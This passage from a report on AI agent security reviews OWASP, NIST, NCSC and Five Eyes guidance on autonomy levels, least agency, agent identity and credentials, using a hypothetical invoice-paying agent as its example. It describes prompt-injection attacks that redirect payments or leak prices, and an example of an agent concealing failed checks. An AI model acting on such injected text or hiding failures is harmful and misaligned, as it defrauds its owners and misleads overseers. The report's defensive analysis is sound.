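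By this count, 13 groups are action-centric (identity, tool and action) and seven are model-centric (model and input). The two groups on records fit neither label, because logging an agent's actions does not limit them.

Six of the placements are debatable. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can target the model or everything around it. Output validation seems model-centric unless the output is a tool call, in which case validation controls an action. Performance monitoring combines tests of whether an agent can evade its safeguards with limits on the resources it uses. Threat modelling and governance mostly regulate the organisation, and defence in depth calls for controls everywhere. The result would be a tie at ten groups each if all six counted as model-centric, or 16 action-centric groups to four model-centric ones if all six counted as action-centric.

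The groups also differ greatly in size, with two recommendations under controlled context and 14 under monitoring and auditing. Some recommendations appear under surprising headings. For example, a ban on agents changing their own privileges is in the group on third-party components. For other recommendations, the type of control depends on how a company implements them. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as a guardrail, but a rule that exists only in the prompt is a model-centric control, regardless of its heading.

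Even with these doubts, the contrast with ETSI's single provision on connected permissions is large. Part of the difference is due to scope, since ETSI's standard also has to suit systems without tools, such as image classifiers.

### OWASP's lists for language models and for agents

OWASP has published a Top 10 for LLM applications since 2023. One of its entries, excessive agency, covers the harm that can follow when developers give an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It ranked sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition keeps the same ten categories but renames one and reorders eight. It attributes the rise of excessive agency to developers giving models more tools.

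The separate Top 10 for agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced in December 2025, divides the same risks into narrower categories. The last column of this table gives the closest entries in the LLM list, with their ranks in 2025 and 2026. The matches are approximate.

| Agentic entry | Example in the invoice agent | Closest LLM entry (2025, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text replaces the task of checking an invoice | Prompt injection (1, 1) |
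| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses its permitted payment tool to pay a criminal | Excessive agency (6, 3) |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker reads the whole department's mail through the agent's access | Excessive agency (6, 3) |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The contract search tool returns malicious instructions after an update | Supply chain (3, 4) |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet leads the agent to write and run a harmful script | Improper output handling (5, 10) |
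| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false account number remains in memory for next month | Data and model poisoning (4, 5); vector and embedding weaknesses (8, 9) |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a message from a supplier's agent | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong exchange rate spreads through hundreds of payments | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a manager to approve a fake bill | Misinformation (9, 7) |
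| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals failed checks to finish its queue | None |

The LLM list has three other entries: sensitive information disclosure (second in both editions), unbounded consumption (up from tenth to sixth) and hidden context exposure, formerly system prompt leakage (down from seventh to eighth). A team that used only the LLM list would find warnings about injection and excessive permissions, but would probably miss forged messages between agents and errors that spread from one automated step to the next.

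The 2026 ranking has better evidence behind it than a vote among experts. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first even though the incident data supported it less. In a 2026 OWASP press release, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said that expert judgement and the incident data match most closely on excessive agency.

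The small number of recorded injections is weak evidence that they are rare. Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in products. A company that pays a forged invoice may call its bank and the police without learning that hidden text caused the payment. The rank of excessive agency has a similar weakness, because researchers can report excessive permissions in a product that no one has exploited. The data are therefore better for finding common flaws than for estimating losses.

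OWASP has changed the advice in its LLM list as well as the rankings. Citadelo reports that the 2026 edition treats prompt injection as impossible to fully prevent and tells developers to design systems assuming that an attacker will fool the model. David C reached the same conclusion for the NCSC. The OWASP list therefore now leads developers to controls outside the model, even though it is about language models.

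### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's classification of attacks has changed in the same direction, though more slowly. The March 2025 edition, which Hamin co-wrote with five others, separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI. It groups both kinds by the attacker's aim: to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information or compromise its supply chain. For generative AI, it adds misuse as a further aim.

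Agents occupy little space in this scheme. The section "Security of Agents" takes up less than one of the about 60 pages before the references. Only one of the 20 lines in the generative half of the index, "compromising connected resources", refers to the systems around the model, and it appears under privacy. The fraud against the invoice agent fits awkwardly there because the attacker wants money and doesn't need private data. An analyst could classify the fraud as indirect prompt injection that corrupts the system's results, but that entry describes how the attacker got in and leaves out the payment.

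The November 2026 draft, by Hamin and four co-authors, adds an index of attacks on agents, but its abstract still classifies attacks by machine-learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include "chatbot" but not "agent".

These choices affect NIST's control overlays, which build on the taxonomy. If an index mentions connected systems only once, the overlay team has little reason to write controls for payment tools. The new index should make those controls easier to write.

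### Whether agent security is a break with the past

When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the agentic list, they claimed that once AI began to act, "the nature of security changed forever". The best support for this claim is that defenders now have to control things that earlier guidance hardly mentions. One is the text that describes a tool to the model. ASD's ACSC warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommends a standard format without persuasive language. A conventional program calls the function its programmer specified, however that function is described. Another is the agent's memory, because an agent can store a sentence from one email as fact and rely on it when making later payments.

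The same agencies nevertheless regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to handle their security within existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. An appendix lists 18 precautions to take before introducing agents, among them strong authentication, least privilege, short-lived credentials and a tested incident plan. Only one, designing systems so that people can detect signs of deception, would be unusual in advice for a payroll system. Computer scientists described least privilege in the 1970s and the confused deputy problem in 1988. Accountants have an even older rule that the person who enters a supplier's bank details should not also release the payment, and that rule alone would have stopped the €4,800 fraud.

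NIST, NSA and CISA take a position between these views. They find that incidents involving highly capable agents show how important traditional security is, and they link their practices to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. They also see new problems in preventing, responding to and reporting incidents, mainly because the systems are agentic and have advanced cyber capabilities.

The evidence suggests that organisations need familiar controls but must apply them in new places. For example, payment limits are an old control, but a company that applied its existing AI standard only to the language model would have no reason to put one between the model and a bank.

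On either view, an agent still differs from conventional software because nobody can list in advance what it will do. A conventional invoice program follows paths that its programmers wrote, so its owner can grant exactly the permissions those paths need and treat anything else as a fault. The invoice agent's model chooses each step after reading text from strangers. ASD's ACSC adds that an agent may act differently even when two prompts appear identical, partly because the model's output involves chance. If the agent has eight tools and makes 12 calls for each invoice, it can make those calls in 8 to the power of 12, or about 69 billion, different sequences, not counting the possible amounts and account numbers. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of these sequences.

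In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems, to AI. NIST presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously instead of relying on their security at release. A fixed limit in the payment tool is still useful under that approach.

Much of the new guidance resembles office rules because employers cannot list an employee's next action either, and they manage with spending limits, approvals and audits. The comparison is imperfect because the agent makes 12,000 calls a month, does not fear dismissal, and can be redirected by one hidden sentence. The Five Eyes agencies caution that governance designed for people does not always transfer well to agents, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

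The company cannot list the possible sequences of calls, but it can list the eight tools and decide what each may do. This makes action-centric controls practical, but checking each call separately can miss harmful combinations. The invoice agent is allowed to read contracts and email suppliers. If it reads one supplier's contract and emails the prices to a competing supplier, each call passes its check, yet the company has leaked a trade secret. Preventing this requires rules about combinations of tools, or less freedom for the agent to choose its next step.

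## Deciding how much autonomy an agent gets

A company decides which tools an agent gets and how freely the agent may use them. In August 2026, Turner reports, the UK's NCSC advised organisations to work out how much autonomy the task needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to make needs little autonomy, while one that pays suppliers overnight needs a lot. The more autonomy an agent has, the more damage a fault or an attack can do before anyone intervenes.

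### Human in, on and out of the loop

The NCSC describes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent runs without human review.

For the invoice company, a human in the loop means a clerk approves all 1,000 payments a month. At two minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, most of a working week. With a human on the loop, the clerk watches payments leave and stops the agent if something looks wrong. If the agent sends 60 payments an hour and the clerk takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the company could lose ten payments, or up to €50,000. With nobody in or on the loop, the losses continue until a supplier or the bank complains.

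People don't always use these terms the same way. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, matches them to agents that only suggest, agents that need approval for each step, and agents that act alone. For Heaton, "human on the loop" therefore means somebody approves every payment, but for Turner it means only that somebody is watching. A contract for the invoice agent should therefore state what the person does and when.

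### Controls that follow from the NCSC's advice

The NCSC recommends some controls at every level of autonomy, including monitoring, an incident plan, and a closed environment (a sandbox) that limits what the agent can reach. Before deployment, the organisation should write down what the agent is for and which "red lines" it must not cross. The agent's instructions should also state when to stop and ask a person. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, because the software around the model may compress earlier text to fit the model's limited input and drop an important rule. It also warns against relying on instructions alone.

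When a failure would do more harm than the organisation is willing to accept, the NCSC suggests adding classifiers or deterministic provers. A classifier sorts inputs or actions into categories, such as suspicious and ordinary emails. A deterministic prover uses fixed logic to check whether an action obeys a rule. In the invoice agent, a classifier could flag hidden text, and a prover could confirm that the account number matches a verified record. The classifier may miss a reworded attack, and the prover, though it gives the same answer every time, can check only the rules someone has written.

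For higher-risk uses, the NCSC also wants human oversight backed by technical controls, a named person or group responsible for the agent, and real-time monitoring. It suggests running agents only in office hours at first, then adding nights and weekends once the controls have worked. If the invoice agent started paying a criminal at 17:00 on Friday and nobody noticed until 09:00 on Monday, it could send €19.2 million in those 64 hours, or whatever the account held. Blocking payments outside office hours removes this risk, and few suppliers mind if an overnight payment waits until morning.

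### Scales based on the user's role

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment, and mentions the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators now share. Agents have no equivalent scale that everyone accepts. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), existing scales measure different things, including the agent's performance, its role and its user's role.

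*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, distinguished by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level | The user's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds a contract when a clerk asks for it | Runs the whole process |
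| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the invoices with a clerk | Can edit or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans the work and asks a clerk about unclear invoices | Can pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work and asks only about major payments or obstacles | Approves, rejects or supplies a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything while a clerk reads the log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

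Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent could still ask for permission before every payment. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it would have high autonomy if it ran all day unsupervised.

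Under the proposal, independent assessors would verify an agent's level by first running it without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a set success rate. They could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. This test would partly measure competence, although the proposal distinguishes competence from autonomy. An invoice agent that needs a clerk to correct its mistakes would get a lower autonomy rating than a more skilled agent with the same bank access, even though the less skilled one may well be more dangerous.

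### Scales based on permissions and boundaries

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published for security teams in November 2025, defines agency as what a system may do and autonomy as how freely it may act without a person. It divides agents into four scopes, with a calendar assistant as the example. In scope 1, the assistant can only look for free times. In scope 2, it proposes a meeting and sends the invitation once a person approves. In scope 3, a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without further approval. In scope 4, the assistant learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without anyone asking.

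AWS expects people to spend less time approving actions at the higher scopes and more time auditing the agent and maintaining complex controls. A company that moves its invoice agent from scope 2 to scope 3 therefore shouldn't count all 33 hours of approvals as time saved.

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels of autonomy, numbered from 0 to 5. The proposal is not a standard. A Level 0 system only gives information. At Level 1 a person approves every action, and at Level 2 a person approves a plan or a batch. A Level 3 agent decides on its own within set boundaries, such as approving expenses of up to $1,000, and refers anything larger to a person. At Level 4, people mostly watch for anomalies. Level 5 agents can set their own goals, and Reavis considers them unsuitable for companies today.

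Reavis also links each level to who must approve the agent. A business owner might approve a Level 1 system and a formal review board a Level 3 system, while Level 4 would need an executive to accept the risk in writing. Reviews would become more frequent, from once a year at Level 1 to perhaps once a week at Level 4. Managers would have a reason to ask for less autonomy, because more autonomy would mean persuading more senior people.

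Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI treats autonomy as one factor among several. IMDA, the government agency behind it, also lists the scope of an agent's actions and whether they are reversible. A summary on Mondaq adds access to sensitive data, task complexity and how much error the field can tolerate.

The next table combines the triggers and controls from the NCSC, AWS and Reavis.

| What raises the level | Control that follows | Source |
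|---|---|---|
| The agent can change things as well as read them | A person approves each consequential change, using strong login and approvals that expire | AWS |
| The agent acts without approval for each step | Enforced boundaries, such as a maximum amount and a list of suppliers | Reavis |
| The agent starts work by itself | Continuous monitoring for anomalies and an override that the agent cannot disable | AWS |
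| The agent has broad scope and people only watch for anomalies | Written risk acceptance by an executive and frequent reviews | Reavis |
| A failure would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance | Classifiers, deterministic provers or other technical controls | Turner, on the NCSC |
| The agent will run at night or at weekends | A period in office hours that shows the controls work | Turner, on the NCSC |

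### Least agency

OWASP's principle of least agency extends least privilege to autonomy, so an agent gets only the access and independence its task needs. *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2026), a page on an independent wiki, lists four tiers under this principle. In the "block" tier, the agent takes no action by itself; in "confirm", it waits for a person's approval; in "notify", it acts and tells a person; and in "auto", it acts freely within its limits.

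Least agency can prevent harm that least privilege allows. For example, the invoice agent could use the tools it needs for its work to email one supplier's prices to a competitor. Under least agency, the company could fix the order of the steps in ordinary software, so that the model extracts the details of an invoice but never chooses whom to email. The agent would then be worse at handling unusual invoices, so a clerk would have to handle more of them.

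Least agency limits both what an agent can do and how independently it acts. The name can mislead, because AWS and Feng and colleagues call only the first "agency" and call the second "autonomy". How much autonomy the principle allows also depends on how the company describes the task. "Prepare payments for approval" needs hardly any autonomy, but "pay suppliers without using staff time" needs almost complete autonomy by definition. The company should describe the result it wants, such as paying correct invoices on time, and leave out the saving in staff time.

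### Low-risk tasks and gradual deployment

ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners set a stricter starting point, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to build in controls that stop an agent from moving on to riskier work by itself. They recommend deploying agents in phases and increasing access and autonomy as operators learn the system's limits. They also recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role and when to reduce it after failures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots in its May 2026 guidance, and considers an agent unready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

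The invoice company could start by letting the agent propose payments while clerks make them. If this goes well, the agent could pay up to €500 to verified accounts during office hours, and later up to €5,000. The company should decide in advance what counts as going well. Even if the agent handles 1,000 invoices without a wrong payment, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, or three wrong payments a month, costing up to €15,000. The 0.3% comes from a common statistical rule: three divided by the number of error-free trials gives an upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

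Even this calculation covers only ordinary errors. If no criminal sent a malicious invoice during the pilot, the result doesn't show how the agent would respond to one. The company needs to test the agent with attacks of its own before raising the limit.

AWS and Reavis both suggest reducing autonomy automatically when something looks wrong. For example, if the invoice agent tried to pay an unverified account, the system could require approval for every payment until somebody had investigated. This works only if the company still has people who can approve payments. A company that has moved its clerks to other jobs would have to either stop payments or let a suspect agent continue. An attacker could also trigger the change on purpose, hoping that clerks tired from reviewing hundreds of requests would approve a false invoice.

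The Five Eyes advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the same document's opening, where the agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". An agent at an electricity company could do only low-risk work, such as summarising maintenance reports, but it's difficult to see how an agent could do only low-risk work while supporting a mission-critical capability. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would not take.

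The limit also changes within the document. The introduction restricts agents to low-risk tasks, whereas the conclusion advises organisations to deploy them incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which leaves room for riskier ones later. The most practical reading is that low-risk use is the default until security practices and standards mature, and that the other controls are for organisations that go further. On either reading, the invoice agent is outside the default because it moves money and reads confidential contracts. The company should record this as a deliberate exception, with a named manager who accepts the risk.

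### The invoice agent on two scales

Under the AWS scheme, the invoice agent belongs in scope 4, the highest, because it starts work when an email arrives, without anyone asking it to. On Reavis's scale it is at Level 3, with two levels above it, because it makes decisions within fixed limits. AWS recommends its most demanding controls for scope 4, including continuous behavioural monitoring, while Reavis would send the agent to a review board and reserve executive approval for Level 4.

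Small changes to the agent show that neither scale fully measures risk. If a clerk clicked "start" each morning, the agent would arguably drop to scope 3, although it would read the same emails and make the same payments. If the company raised the payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000, the possible loss would increase tenfold, but the agent would stay in scope 4 and at Level 3. If the company held each payment until the next day so that a clerk could cancel it, the agent would be much safer, but its place on either scale might not change.

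A single scale combines properties that can vary separately. AWS's four scopes raise agency and autonomy together, from none to full, although AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with more dimensions. Reavis also accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and asks whether any agent should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions.

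Supervision can also reduce risk less than the difference in autonomy levels suggests. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the user approves with a simple click. An unsupervised agent that only sorts old invoices may therefore be safer than a supervised one that pays new ones, since a clerk who approves the wrong payment may never recover the money.

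Heaton points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak data if it can see private information, read text from outsiders and make outgoing connections. An outsider could hide instructions in that text telling the agent to put a confidential price into a web address and then visit it. Restricting the agent to approved destinations removes most of this risk, but it doesn't change how closely the agent is supervised.

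There is little evidence on whether the levels predict harm. AWS, Reavis, and Feng and colleagues give no incident rates for their levels. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations using agents have no formal way of classifying autonomy. The accountancy body ICAEW reports that the UK AI Security Institute found human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage in one test case. That supports keeping people involved, but one case cannot show how much safer a lower level is.

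A useful study would need to record how many agents ran at each level of autonomy, for how long, and how many incidents they caused. It would also have to account for how companies assign autonomy. If they give the most freedom to well-tested agents with harmless jobs, highly autonomous agents could have fewer incidents even if autonomy makes incidents worse.

### Facts that should decide

Without such data, the company can start by calculating the most money it could lose before someone stops the agent. It multiplies the maximum number of payments per hour by the limit on each payment and the number of hours the agent could run before someone stops it. Even if the company cuts the hourly limit to ten payments, a fault that lasts a 64-hour weekend could cost €3.2 million at €5,000 per payment. A company that can't afford that loss should lower one of the three numbers, whatever the agent's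 level of autonomy.

The company should also check whether it can undo each action, whether text from strangers can influence the action, and what private data could leave the system. The answers differ between actions, so the company should set autonomy separately for each one. Reavis raises this as an open question because it would make an autonomy scale more complicated, but the extra work is small for one agent with eight tools.

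The invoice agent could read invoices and compare them with contracts unsupervised, as long as it could connect only to approved systems. It could also pay verified accounts unsupervised during office hours, if the amount matched the contract and a low hourly limit applied. A person should always approve a change of bank details, because the €4,800 fraud depends on such a change.

These decisions can go out of date. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still fits their tolerance for risk. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate an agent's rating under the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. If the company later lets the invoice agent issue refunds, it should decide separately how much autonomy the agent gets for that task, even if the agent has paid suppliers correctly for a year.

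## Giving each agent its own identity

A payment tool can apply one limit to the invoice agent and another to the payroll program only if it can tell them apart. So the agent needs its own identity, meaning a name that no other program or person uses and a credential to prove it. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as a password, an API key or a certificate. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, describes a common pattern in which people instead let an agent use their personal or work credentials.

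### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent is through an existing account. Suppose the company has a service account (an account for programs) that already runs payroll and the nightly backup. If €4,800 goes to a criminal, the bank's records show only that the service account made the payment, so investigators can't tell which of the three programs was responsible. They also can't shut out the agent alone, because changing the password stops payroll and the backup until somebody updates them.

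Running the agent under a clerk's login causes different problems. The records attribute payments to the clerk that the clerk never saw. Disabling the account to stop the agent also locks out the clerk, and when the clerk leaves the company, the IT department must either break the agent or keep a former employee's account open. NIST objects to running agents under a user's account partly because it undermines non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that nobody can plausibly deny an action. NIST gives payments as one example of where non-repudiation matters most.

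*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant that runs on a reused service account with broad permissions. Two weeks after launch, auditors find orders beyond its authority and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. A separate identity would have let the company set permissions for the assistant alone and suspend it without disturbing other programs, but it would not have prevented these problems unless the permissions were also narrower.

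Shared keys are also easier to steal, because copies are stored in more places. ASD's ACSC warns that a thief who uses a trusted agent's identity may go unnoticed, because detection tools look for unusual behaviour and the activity appears to come from a legitimate agent.

### From registration to retirement

The Five Eyes agencies want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", an entity that other systems can recognise and grant rights to. They recommend a trusted registry that ties each identity to authorised roles. The invoice agent's entry could contain its name, the manager responsible, its purpose, its eight tools, the version in use and a renewal deadline, though the agencies don't prescribe the fields.

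The company then issues the agent a cryptographic identity. The agent's software generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one. A certificate authority, a service the company trusts to vouch for keys, signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the invoice agent. To prove its identity, the software signs a fresh random message with the private key, and the receiving system checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. Unlike a password or an API key, the private key never crosses the network.

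The scaffolding should hold the private key and keep it out of the prompt, because hidden text in an email can't make the model reveal a key it has never received. However, NIST reports that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. An agent could use it to obtain the user's password and then act as the user. The MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

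When the agent connects to the payment tool, each should check the other's identity. ASD's ACSC recommends mutual transport layer security (mutual TLS) for every call between agents or from an agent to a service. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, whereas on an ordinary website only the site does. An impostor then can't pose as either the agent or the payment tool.

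The agencies go too far when they say that mutual TLS ensures non-repudiation. It authenticates the connection but leaves no signed copy of each request, so a company that must prove who ordered a particular payment needs a signature on the order itself. Mutual TLS also doesn't check whether a request is legitimate, so the agent could send the fraudulent €4,800 payment over an authenticated connection.

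For everyday access, the agent can exchange its certificate for a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as permission for a limited time. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. NIST recommends tokens with narrow permissions that only one service will accept, and credentials as short-lived as the agents that use them. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The agent signs a proof for each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A thief who controls the agent's machine may be able to use both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

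Registries go out of date, so ASD's ACSC advises organisations to compare theirs periodically with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. If a registry lists 40 agents and a scan finds 43, five of them unregistered, then two registered agents are not running, and the company should find out whether anyone still needs them. The scan can miss an agent on a laptop that uses an employee's login, because it looks like the employee. NIST notes that such local agents are hard to manage from a central registry.

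To retire the invoice agent, the company must remove its registry entry, revoke its certificate and cancel its tokens and grants in every other system, including the grant for the finance department's mailboxes. Attackers can use forgotten credentials, and NIST warns that another agent might find one and use it to gain more access in pursuit of its own goal. A cancelled token can also keep working until it expires, because many services check its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Giving tokens a short lifetime limits this delay.

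### What a stolen credential could cost

The invoice agent is allowed to make 60 payments an hour, each of up to €5,000. A thief who copies a credential that is valid for eight hours can make 480 payments, worth up to €2.4 million. If the credential is valid for only ten minutes, the limit drops to ten payments, worth up to €50,000, so the maximum loss falls in proportion to the credential's lifetime.

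These figures assume that the thief copies the credential as soon as the company issues it, always pays the maximum and goes unnoticed. They also assume that the company's account holds enough money and that the payment tool accepts the thief's account number. If the tool pays only verified accounts, the thief can still send wrong payments to real suppliers but can't easily collect the money.

The €50,000 figure also depends on the payment tool spacing payments one minute apart. If the tool only counts payments over the past hour, the thief could send all 60 at once, for a loss of €300,000. If the count restarts on the hour, a thief who begins at 13:55 could send 60 payments before 14:00 and 60 after, for a loss of €600,000. The company should check how the tool counts payments before relying on the €50,000 figure.

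The weakest assumption is that the thief can't get another credential. Someone who can read the log file where the agent leaves its tokens can copy a new one every ten minutes, and someone with the private key can request new tokens directly. Until the company finds the leak, the token's short lifetime doesn't limit the thief's access. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal a credential, because the real agent makes the payment with a valid one.

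Short lifetimes also make the agent more dependent on the service that issues credentials. The agent must renew its credential 48 times in an eight-hour day, and it stops within ten minutes if the service fails. This is a reasonable tradeoff for invoices, which can wait an hour. A hospital that used an agent to route urgent test results might choose a longer lifetime or a backup issuer.

### NIST's identity project

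NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is working on more detailed instructions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the project in February and suggested studying three uses of agents: helping staff with everyday work, analysing security information and responding to it, and developing and deploying software. The invoice agent is closest to the agents in the first group, which also need access to several data sources.

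The concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work because a company has less control over them. This excludes the suppliers' agents that exchange messages with the invoice agent. The paper lists six candidate standards or pairs of standards.

| Candidate | What it does | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and relies on existing identity standards | Searching the contract database |
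| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant access | Reading email |
| OpenID Connect | Adds information about who logged in to OAuth | Identifying the clerk who starts a task |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Issuing the agent's certificate |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Retiring the agent everywhere |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and objects | Allowing payments only to suppliers marked as verified |

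SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, can manage an agent's accounts but can't authenticate the agent or authorize its actions, so the company would need to combine several of these standards.

Much of the concept paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. Other questions concern tamper-proof logs, delegated authority and ways to limit the damage from prompt injection.

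The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk by one of the paper's authors at a conference. In its reply to NIST's separate January request on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained results that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

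NIST's August post draws on the comments and names five bad practices: sharing credentials, keeping them valid for too long, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. It presents them as old identity problems that agents make worse. NIST says lost and misused long-lived tokens have caused many serious incidents over the years, but it doesn't count them or compare agents with and without separate identities. The case for separate identities therefore rests mostly on experience with ordinary software.

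On 27 October, Booth and three colleagues published the post on design tenets for systems that manage agent identities. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis and offers a summary of the responses, but the project's planned practice guide, with worked examples from NIST's laboratories, has not yet been published. An industry document, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), reached version 1.0 in March.

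### An identity for something that changes

Suppose the company registers the invoice agent on Monday. By Friday, the provider has updated the model, a developer has edited the standing instructions and added a refund tool, and the agent's memory contains notes on 200 more invoices. The agent still has the same certificate, but the manager who approved it on Monday might not approve it now.

Booth and colleagues ask whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether the identity should belong to particular hardware, software or an organisation. One option is to attach the identity to the environment the agent runs in, as companies already do for packaged programs in the cloud. This makes the identity practical to issue and check, but the agent's instructions or memory can change while the environment stays the same.

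The company could instead derive the identity from a fingerprint of the model version, instructions and tool list. Any change to these would produce a new identity, which the payment tool would refuse until somebody approved it. This would catch the new refund tool, but it would also stop the agent whenever a developer corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. Including the agent's memory in the fingerprint would be impractical, because the agent adds a note after every invoice and would need about 1,000 new identities a month.

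The right choice depends on what the identity is for. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why people want to identify agents, after the subject kept coming up at IETF meetings. The company needs a stable name linked to a manager to hold someone responsible, a way to tell copies apart to stop a faulty one, and the agent's version to know whether the last review still applies. Flanagan also raises the privacy of the people behind agents. If the invoice agent's identifier included a clerk's name, every supplier it contacted would learn who the clerk was.

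In one workable design, the invoice agent has a permanent name, and each running copy has its own short-lived credential that identifies the approved version of its model, instructions and tools. The payment tool accepts requests only from approved versions. Memory needs separate protection, since it changes too often for anyone to approve each version.

### What attestation proves

A payment tool can't rely on an agent's own report of its version. Attestation provides evidence of what code is running. In the strongest form, a chip computes a hash of the software as it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash with a key that ordinary programs can't read. Another system then checks the hash against a list of approved software before issuing a credential.

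SPIRE can do something similar without measuring everything in hardware. When a program requests an identity, SPIRE queries the operating system for details such as the program's user account and software package. If the details match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate. An attacker who controls the operating system may be able to falsify these details, so the reliability of the check depends on the security of the machine.

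Either method could stop a criminal who replaced the invoice agent's scaffolding with a version that skipped the contract check, but not the €4,800 fraud, which changes no code. In that attack, the approved scaffolding gives the approved model a malicious email, and the model requests the payment. Even a hash of the model's parameters would show only that they were the ones the company had tested, not how the model would respond to an email the company had never tried. A model can also respond differently to the same email on another run.

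Attestation also covers only what the company can measure, and many companies use a model that runs on a provider's computers. The invoice company could attest its own scaffolding, but it would have to trust the provider about which model answered, unless the provider offered attestation too. It should at least request a fixed model version, because a general name such as "latest" can refer to a different model from one day to the next.

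### Existing workload identity or a new scheme

SPIFFE is a standard that already gives identities to workloads, or running programs, in many data centres. NIST favours building on such standards. It says SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 already provide ways to identify and authorise agents inside a company, while newer work extends them. One example is Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF project on identities for programs that work across several systems.

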